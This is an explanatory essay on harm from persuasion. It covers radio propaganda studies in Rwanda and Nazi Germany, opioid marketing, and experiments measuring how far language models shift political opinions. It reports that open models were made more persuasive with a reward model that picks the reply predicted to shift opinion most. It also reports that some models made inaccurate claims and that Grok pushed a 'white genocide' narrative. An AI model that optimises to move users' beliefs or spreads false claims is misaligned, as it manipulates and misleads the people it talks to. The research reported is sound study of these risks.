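# Harm through AI persuasion and influence, and how to attribute it

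## What it means to cause harm by persuasion

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour by communication, without force or threat. Most persuasion is harmless, and teachers, doctors and friends rely on it. But someone who talks a pensioner into a worthless investment, or a crowd into burning down a house, has done harm with words alone. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made fluent text very cheap to produce. They can write a campaign's posts, argue with a voter for half an hour, or advise a lonely person every night. People worry both that someone will use such a system to influence others and that the system itself, because of its training or instructions, will influence the people who talk to it.

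### The basic terms

Suppose a café owner wants her neighbour to sign a petition against a bus lane planned for their street. If she shows him traffic counts and her own takings and lets him judge, she is using rational persuasion. If she dwells on a child who might be run over, knowing that the risk is tiny and that he once lost a niece in an accident, she is manipulating him, which means influencing him by deceiving him or exploiting a weakness instead of giving him reasons he could assess. If she tells him the town will also abolish all parking, knowing this is false, she is deceiving him, which means deliberately giving him a false belief. If she is also his landlady and says she will raise his rent unless he signs, she is coercing him, which means using a threat to get his signature regardless of what he thinks about the bus lane.

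She might also try to persuade the whole town. If she hands out ten thousand leaflets with a slogan and only her side of the story, she is spreading propaganda, which is one-sided messaging to a mass audience to promote a cause. Propaganda can be true, and it can carry its maker's name. If she hires a firm to run forty accounts that pose as unconnected residents, she is running an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to shape what an audience believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it.

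Persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a part of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation, so the café owner who lies about parking is doing all three. It keeps coercion separate because coercion restricts the choices a person has. Real conversations also mix types of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The boundary of manipulation is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden, and nagging need not deceive anyone,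 yet most people would count both as manipulation.

The terms "influence operation" and "propaganda" describe scale and organisation, and apply whether or not the content is false or the activity illegal. The European Union uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) for manipulative, coordinated activity by foreign actors and their proxies. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes even this activity as mostly not illegal.

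### From message to harm

For a message to cause harm by persuasion, someone has to produce it, it has to reach a person, and that person has to pay attention to it, accept it and act on it. The action then has to hurt somebody.

Researchers divide this chain into different numbers of steps. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use two, "receive" and "accept", and criticize research on AI for looking almost entirely at the second. The psychologist William McGuire used twelve, which are listed in The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*. They include remembering the message and retrieving it later, and a person must pass every earlier step to reach the next. Huhman, Heitzler and Wong (2004), who worked on a US government campaign to get children exercising, drew on McGuire in *The VERB™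 Campaign Logic Model* to conclude that a campaign needs very high exposure to have a measurable effect on the population, because part of the audience drops out at every stage.

This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly the losses add up. An operator (the person or organisation running an influence operation) wants to turn a million people against a minority group and can use either a short post or a long, skilful chatbot conversation. Each percentage is a share of the people who got through the step above.

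| Step | Short post | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The message reaches them | 20%: 200,000 | 0.2%: 2,000 |
| They pay attention | 25%: 50,000 | 50%: 1,000 |
| They accept it | 4%: 2,000 | 40%: 400 |
| They act on it | 5%: 100 | 5%: 20 |
| The act harms someone | 10%: 10 | 10%: 2 |

For the post, 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one harmful act per 100,000 people in the audience. The conversation is ten times as convincing but causes a fifth as much harm, because it reaches a hundredth as many people. If the operator found a way to reach 20% of the audience with it, the figure in the last row would rise to 200. So a very persuasive message can cause little harm while few people see it, and that harm can rise suddenly if someone finds a way to reach many more.

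This arithmetic is a simplification. People who choose to read a message often agree with it already, so the acceptance rate may be high even when hardly anyone changed their mind. Readers also pass messages on, which starts the chain again with a new audience. Investigators grade this spread using the six categories of the Breakout Scale. Even if only a small percentage of readers act, the harm can be serious, since ten harmful acts may be ten beatings.

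*Good Arts, Good Mental Health* (Davies, Pescud and colleagues, 2025) measured most of the steps from noticing a message to acting on it, using a real campaign with the benign message that music, reading or painting can help people's mental health. After the campaign had run for four weeks in Western Australia, the study surveyed 661 people. Of these, 157 had noticed the message, 77 of those understood it, 75 of those agreed with it, and 54 of those, or 8% of the sample, intended to act on it. The survey did not follow up to see whether they did. The campaign lost most people because they did not notice the message or did not understand it, rather than because they disagreed with it.

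In the same survey, the researchers also explained the message to all 661 respondents, including those who had never noticed the campaign, and 274 of them (42%) then said it made them think of acting. This matters for reading AI research, because an experiment that puts a message directly in front of people measures something like the 42%, while the effect of a real campaign is closer to the 8%. Some of those 54 people would presumably have picked up a book anyway.

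### How to read the size of an effect

Most persuasion studies measure the acceptance step and report it in one of two units. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report their results in both. They recruited 3,160 US voters to use a chatbot they had built. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the other side. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

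A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Surveys use different scales, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, so researchers divide effects by the SD to make them roughly comparable. Here one SD was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so the open conversation moved the average answer by about half a point. If 100 people were lined up by opinion, assuming a bell-shaped spread, an effect of 0.36 SD would move someone from the middle to about 64th place, and an effect of 0.034 SD would move them to about 51st.

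Percentage points measure the change in the share of people who hold a view. If support goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or 10%. Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the hidden campaign shifted it by 1.

A shift in attitudes measured in SDs need not match the change in percentage points. A person who goes from "strongly oppose" to "oppose" changes the average but adds no vote, while a small push to people close to switching sides can add many. The open conversation's effect is about ten times the hidden campaign's in SDs and about twenty times in percentage points, but the second ratio is unreliable because the confidence interval for the hidden campaign's 1-point effect includes zero (−1.6 to 3.7).

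The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone in the group, including the 40% who never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 SD among them (0.034 divided by 0.6). That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so failing to reach 40% of the group explains only some of the gap. The rest must have another cause, perhaps that a passing remark has little effect.

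### Who bears the harm

El-Sayed and colleagues sort the harms of AI persuasion into eight kinds: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy, and autonomy. It also helps to identify who is harmed, because that changes which steps of the chain matter.

The person harmed is often the one who was persuaded, who may lose savings or stop taking a medicine. This can happen even if the persuader didn't lie. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder.

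Sometimes the victim took no part in the conversation. If an AI persuades someone to commit violence, the victim is harmed only if that person carries it out. Defamation can do harm through belief alone, because a teacher loses his reputation once enough of his neighbours believe a false story about him, even if none of them acts on it.

Persuasion can also harm goods that people share, such as fair elections and trust in what they read. A tiny effect on each person can then matter a great deal. If one percent of a town's 100,000 voters switch sides, the margin changes by 2,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close race, though no single voter is noticeably worse off. A message can also damage trust without convincing anyone. Residents who learn that forty accounts in their local forum were fake may stop believing the real ones too.

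Akbulut and colleagues add a harm that arises before any of these. In their view, trying to get around a person's judgement wrongs that person whether or not it works. They call this process harm and separate it from outcome harm, the damage that follows when the person changes a belief or behaviour in a way that is bad for them. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, they found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour, so the two need to be measured separately.

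### Harm through someone else's choice

Outcome harms usually depend on a decision by someone other than the speaker, such as a listener who transfers money or throws a stone. One might think that because the listener chose freely, the listener bears all the blame.

Fraud and incitement are the standard reasons for rejecting a general rule that persuaders aren't responsible for what their listeners choose to do. A fraud victim hands over money willingly, but because of a false belief that the fraudster supplied, so the choice was not properly the victim's own. A rioter, by contrast, may know exactly what he is doing and be fully responsible for it. The person who urged him on is also responsible, and neither person's responsibility reduces the other's.

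Ordinary manipulation falls somewhere between these, and philosophers have not settled where. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have explored whether it also makes the manipulated person less responsible for what they then do.

A persuader might also argue that everyone is under influence all the time, so a little more changes nothing. The same encyclopedia answers a similar defence with an example. Passengers on a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, and Jones uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse the shove.

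A persuader isn't to blame for every harm that follows. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. It would be strange to blame whoever recommended the meal in good faith. Blame has to depend partly on what the speaker knew, intended and could have foreseen. It is harder to assign when the speaker is a chatbot, because there may be no person who intended the particular sentence that did the harm. We then have to ask what the people who trained the model, wrote its instructions or sold it could have foreseen.

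### Three questions called attribution

Someone has to establish what happened before anyone can assign blame. This is usually called attribution, and people use the word for three separate questions: who ran the campaign, whether they used AI, and what the campaign changed.

Smith and colleagues use "attribution" to mean identifying who ran an influence operation. Investigators may identify only the country the actors worked from, or they may identify an organisation, show that it was acting for a government, or name the individuals who did the work. Whether the operator used AI is a separate question, because the operator is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the posts.

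Measuring what the campaign changed requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Measuring what the AI added is a narrower task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it. AI persuasion can have a large effect but provide almost no uplift. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, and it moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale compared with an unrelated video. A three-minute film of a teacher making the same case moved opinion by 0.349 points, so the chatbot had no measurable advantage over the film in that experiment.

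An episode that Velez and colleagues recount shows that answering one of the three questions may not answer the others. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. It was clear that AI was involved and which company was behind it, but we cannot tell from this which person caused the change or on whose orders. We also cannot tell how many users came to believe the claim, how many trusted Grok less afterwards, and how many were unaffected.

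## What propaganda, campaigning and marketing did before AI

Persuasion has caused serious harm, including deaths. The best evidence comes from radio propaganda in Nazi Germany and Rwanda and from the marketing of opioid painkillers in the United States. There is also good evidence that most attempts to change votes in ordinary elections have very little effect. Whether these findings conflict depends on how researchers measured the effects.

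### How hills make an experiment

Measuring the effect of a propaganda station would be easy if someone had chosen at random which villages could hear it. Comparing listeners with non-listeners is a poor substitute, because people who already hate their neighbours are more likely to tune in to a station that insults those neighbours. Comparing places near the transmitter with places far away has a similar problem, because the owners probably built it where they expected a friendly audience.

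Researchers can use terrain to get around this. A ridge between a transmitter and a village can block the signal, while another village at the same distance and altitude has clear reception. The ridge has nothing to do with anyone's politics, so once researchers have accounted for distance and the village's own terrain, the remaining differences in reception are close to random. Researchers call this a natural experiment. The economist Benjamin Olken used the idea in a 2009 study of television and radio in Indonesian villages, and others soon applied it to propaganda.

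Researchers using this method should check that villages with and without reception were similar before the broadcasts began, and that a station with different content does not have the same effect.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority, and by late July at least 500,000 Tutsi were dead. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to exterminate them. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

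*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. It calculated the station's reception in each 90-by-90-metre square of the country, then compared reception in 1,065 villages with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. It compared villages only with others in the same commune, a small district, so broad regional differences could not explain the result.

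Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no reception. Most villages had poor reception, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part in the genocide, or 10% of all participants. The share was 29% for militias and other organised groups and 6.5% for ordinary civilians.

Most of RTLM's effect on militia violence came from reception in the surrounding area. When more people within ten kilometres of a village could hear the station, more people in the village joined militia violence. These spillovers account for about 16,000 militia participants, compared with 6,000 from reception in the village itself. In interviews with other researchers, killers described groups arriving from neighbouring hills and pressing local men to work harder at the killing.

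The study passed both checks. Reception was unrelated to the village characteristics the study could test, and reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no significant effect on violence. But prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation, and they don't count deaths. The study's figure of about 50,000 deaths assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which it calls speculative.

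It is also unclear how much of the 10% came from persuasion. RTLM told Hutus that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that those who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener who joined in because of that threat was coerced, while one who joined because he could now loot safely was acting on true information. The study cannot distinguish these people from listeners who came to hate their neighbours.

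### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had already disputed the popular picture of killers in Rwanda following orders from a radio. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on his survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered a question about radio said it had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that an official, a prominent neighbour or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

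Straus also found that most of the killing happened before mid-May, while most of the extreme broadcasts on record came later. That record is thin, since only four of the 34 surviving transcripts were from the worst month and eleven had no date. Straus concluded that radio had only "marginal and conditional effects". A later version, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), keeps that conclusion.

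The interviews are compatible with the 10% estimate. If radio influenced a few militia leaders, who then recruited men from house to house, those men would truthfully say that a person, not a broadcast, had persuaded them to join.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, makes a different objection, that reception is a poor measure of listening. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars, and Rwandans probably did much the same. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. A village that the map shows with bad reception might therefore have heard plenty of what RTLM broadcast.

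This is a good reason to distrust the precise figure, but it does not show that the figure is too high. Random errors in measuring exposure would make the effect look smaller than it was. Errors would exaggerate it only if they were related to violence, which is possible, but nobody has shown that they were.

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps predict its violence. Given two villages, the statistical model picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it. This doesn't rule out an effect of radio, because a cause responsible for a tenth of the violence might add very little to a prediction when so many other things differ between villages.

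The most serious challenge is *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), which used new data on RTLM's coverage and what it describes as more accurate measures of participation. It found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part, but it did find that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage. Straus had found little sign of this, but he had no reliable map of the station's range and had to compare four guesses at it.

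So the claim that RTLM caused 10% of the participation is in serious doubt. There is better evidence that RTLM helped the killing start sooner, which mattered in a genocide that lasted about a hundred days.

### Radio and the rise of the Nazis

Germany is an unusual test case because the same radio network carried opposite messages within a few years. Before 1929 it broadcast almost no politics. From 1929 the democratic government used it to promote its own side and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and in the five weeks before the March election he spoke on the radio 16 times, while the Nazis shut out almost all other parties.

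*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares votes across more than 900 districts where radio signals varied in strength. In 1928, when radio was apolitical, signal strength had no significant effect on the Nazi vote. In 1930 the Nazis gained less where reception was better, but in March 1933 they gained more in those districts.

| Election | Radio content | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
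|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Against the Nazis | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The 2.9 points in 1933 were about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. Radio did not bring Hitler to power, because he was already chancellor and his party had won 33% of the vote without its help. If anything, radio had previously limited the party's support.

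The evidence of direct harm comes from later in the 1930s. Adena and colleagues counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, when deportation often began with a neighbour's denunciation. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger raised deportations by 21% and also increased the number of antisemitic letters residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

These effects depended heavily on what listeners already believed. Radio increased deportations most in places with a long history of antisemitism, measured partly by whether residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places where a Jewish community had lived without such attacks, Nazi radio reduced deportations and letters. This drop suggests that at least part of the effect was persuasion. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could denounce Jews with impunity, denunciations probably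 would not have fallen anywhere.

The design is weaker than the Rwandan one in one respect. Much of Germany is flat, so the researchers could not rely on hills alone and also had to use distance from transmitters, which stood in or near big cities. Cities differ from villages in many ways, and although the researchers controlled for population, occupation, religion, earlier votes and distance to the nearest city, differences they could not measure may remain.

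The change of sign in 1933 is the study's best evidence that hidden differences between districts don't explain the result, because any such difference would have had to reverse its effect just as the content changed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking opponents' meetings in those weeks, and that terror may have had a different effect in places with good reception.

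### The persuasion rate

A shift of 2.9 points in the national vote does not tell us how persuasive the broadcasts were, because many voters never heard them and others were going to vote Nazi anyway. Economists correct for both with the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and would not otherwise have done what it urged:

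f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of people who behave as the message urges, and e is the share exposed to it. T and C mark the treated and control groups, and y0 is the share who would have behaved that way without any message.

Suppose a party controls a radio station. In villages with good reception, 70% of adults listen and 44.2% vote for the party. In villages behind a ridge, 20% listen and 41.2% vote for it. An extra 50 listeners per hundred adults thus bring 3 extra votes. At that rate, the 20 listeners behind the ridge account for 1.2 votes, so 40% would have voted for the party without any broadcasts. The persuasion rate is

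f = 100 × (0.442 − 0.412)/(0.70 − 0.20) × 1/(1 − 0.40) = 100 × 0.06 × 1.67 = 10%

The station persuaded one in ten of the listeners it could have persuaded, yet the vote differed by only 3 points between the two groups of villages. A fairly persuasive message can therefore produce only a modest difference in votes.

For Germany, Adena and colleagues calculate persuasion rates of 36.8% for the anti-Nazi broadcasts of 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933. They list 12% for Fox News in the United States and 65% for an independent Russian television channel that urged people in 1999 not to vote for the governing party. It is generally easier to persuade people not to vote for a party than to vote for it, since they can stay at home.

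These figures are rough. The German ones assume that four voters listened per radio subscription, and fewer listeners would mean a higher rate. The formula also assumes that a message affects only those who receive it. That was probably false in Rwanda, since people who heard RTLM recruited people who had not.

### Selling opioids to doctors

Commercial persuasion has also led to deaths. In 1996 the American company Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and its sales representatives told doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive the drug was.

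The economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell measured the consequences of Purdue's marketing of OxyContin in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022). A few states made doctors write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Purdue expected this to put doctors off and appears to have marketed the drug less there. These states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as the others. Before the drug's launch, they had higher rates of overdose deaths than other states. Soon afterwards this reversed, and their overdose deaths grew more slowly for the next twenty years.

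The forms also discouraged prescribing directly, so we can't use the comparison to work out how many patients died because of the sales pitch and how many because a strong new opioid was available. But the two causes are hard to separate in practice, since patients could get the drug only if a doctor was willing to prescribe it, and the company had misled the doctors.

### Why most campaigning does so little

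*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some American voters by post, by phone or at the door and left others alone. The best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the change had usually faded by the time people voted. Contact had more effect in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on a party label.

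Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. Watching one ad moved opinion of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack ads and positive ads.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect such results. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argues that people check a message against what they already believe and what they know of the speaker's competence and motives, and that they are more likely to reject something true than to accept something false. On this view, propaganda mostly succeeds with people who are already inclined to agree with it. Danning cites a US study consistent with this, which found that the arrival of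 broadband increased racist hate crimes only in areas that were already more racist.

Propaganda could still be dangerous if Mercier is right. A propagandist who wants a massacre does not need to convert a tolerant population when enough people are already hostile and waiting for permission.

### What made the difference

The two sets of results are closer than they first appear. The 51,000 people whom RTLM may have drawn into the genocide were about 0.7% of Rwanda's population. An effect that small would usually go unnoticed in an election, but in Rwanda it was terrible because each of those people could kill.

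The campaign experiments also measure a narrower effect, that of one more leaflet or advertisement on people who have already heard from both sides for months. In the radio studies, one side had the country's most powerful medium to itself. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, and RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six points higher. One likely reason is that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

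Whether listeners already agreed with the message clearly mattered in Germany, where the same broadcasts increased deportations in some places and reduced them in others. Prior agreement explains less about American campaign advertising, which had little effect on anyone, including the candidate's own supporters.

Repetition may also matter, since radio reached people every day, but neither radio study varied how often people heard the message. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot had less effect than a single open conversation, which is some reason to doubt that repetition matters.

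State backing makes a message more believable, and it can also assure people that they won't be punished for acting on it. The Rwandan radio station RTLM could promise listeners that the police would not stop them from attacking Tutsi, and the new government kept that promise. An advertisement that calls a candidate dangerous can't offer a voter the same protection if he attacks her supporters.

Finally, people find it easier to join violence when they expect others to join. In Rwanda, militia violence did not rise with RTLM reception until a large part of a village could hear the station, and then it rose sharply, although the estimates are imprecise. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues suggest that broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who started the killing. Voters can act without expecting others to join them, so a campaign has to persuade them one at a time.

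## Why conversations with AI change minds

Persuading people one at a time has always taken a lot of labor because a person had to hold each conversation, but a language model can hold thousands at once. In experiments, chatting with a model for about ten minutes moves people's political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. The best explanation so far is that the model gives people far more facts, or apparent facts, than a human could in the same time.

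### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of survey experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used the same basic procedure throughout:

1. The participant rates three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, according to how far he or she agrees, and explains the rating in writing.
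2. A computer assigns the participant at random either to a model with instructions to argue for one side or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation.
3. The participant and the model take between two and ten turns each. The average was seven, over nine minutes.
4. The participant rates the same statements again.
5. In one of the studies, the researchers also asked participants for their views a month later.

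If the control group ends with an average rating of 50 and the other group with 60, the effect is 10 points. Researchers need the control group because people often give a slightly different answer the second time anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the conversation. The researchers call these percentage points, but they are points on a scale of agreement, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean 10% of people changed sides.

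Across three studies, 42,357 people gave 76,977 responses, since many took part more than once. Their conversations involved 19 models and 707 issues, and moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more than the message did.

The political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues, however, had found that neither customised messages nor conversations with a model worked better than a single basic argument, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. Their experiments were much smaller, and a small experiment can easily miss a difference of three points. The larger study is therefore better evidence on whether conversation helps at all.

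### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes one model more persuasive than another.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
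| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive when all the models received the same further training. Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different and undisclosed ways, size didn't reliably help. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the gain presumably came from OpenAI's post-training, the further training that gives a finished model a particular behaviour. On the study's trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than 3.5 points.

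The researchers then tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first was to have models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier study, which had almost no effect. The second used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

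Persuasion training made open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, about a third more persuasive on average. The largest gain was 51%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with a modest budget could do the same, and the safeguards that large companies build into their own models would not prevent it.

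Instructions mattered about as much as training. The researchers gave models one of eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, 27% more so than models simply told to be persuasive. That simple instruction worked better than moral appeals or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing.

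Personalisation added surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. The researchers told the model what participants thought and why, and in later studies also their age, gender, party and other details. No method added more than one point. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but clearly more persuasive once it had a little personal information. The average effect may be small partly because any conversation is already partly personal. A model can answer a participant's objections without knowing the participant's age.

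### Information density

Because the factual instruction worked well, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything the study tested, and 75% among commercial models.

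Another clue is that the open models made about one more claim per conversation when they used the reward model, even though its only task was to pick replies that would change opinions.

This evidence isn't conclusive. With only eight instructions to compare, the correlation between claims and persuasion is uncertain (0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99). An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or confidence. A better test would be to limit a persuasive model to fewer words and see whether its advantage disappears.

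### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that test as part of a comparison between models and people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They collected 18,978 text conversations from 6,923 people without telling them whether the other party was human.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best performers in most groups won up to £1,000. One group had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

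| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

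The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for making them feel understood.

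This is strong evidence that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, not because it had a rhetorical skill the debaters lacked. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims made the difference, because the limit changed length, speed and number of claims at once. Also, going by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. Their individual claims were apparently more persuasive, or they also persuaded in some other way.

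*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven recent models and found that an instruction to use information had no overall advantage over a plain one. Larger shifts in opinion were associated with calls to action, but not with explicit sources and numbers. Perhaps newer models supply plenty of facts without being told to, in which case the instruction would change little. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that the 27% gain holds for every model and issue.

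The contest also put the humans at some disadvantage, because the software disabled copying and pasting and they couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers to paste would have been faster. The experiment did not test how a canvasser would do face to face.

### Candidates are harder to sell than policies

Most of these experiments concern policies, on which many people have no firm view. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

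In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, and new information probably changes people's minds less when they already know so much.

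The researchers also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue less tied to party loyalty. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. This matches earlier campaign experiments, in which contact with voters had more effect in referendums than in general elections.

Lin and colleagues also found that the models mostly used relevant facts and evidence and used few sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of the models' factual claims were wrong. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

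### More claims, more errors

In the study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

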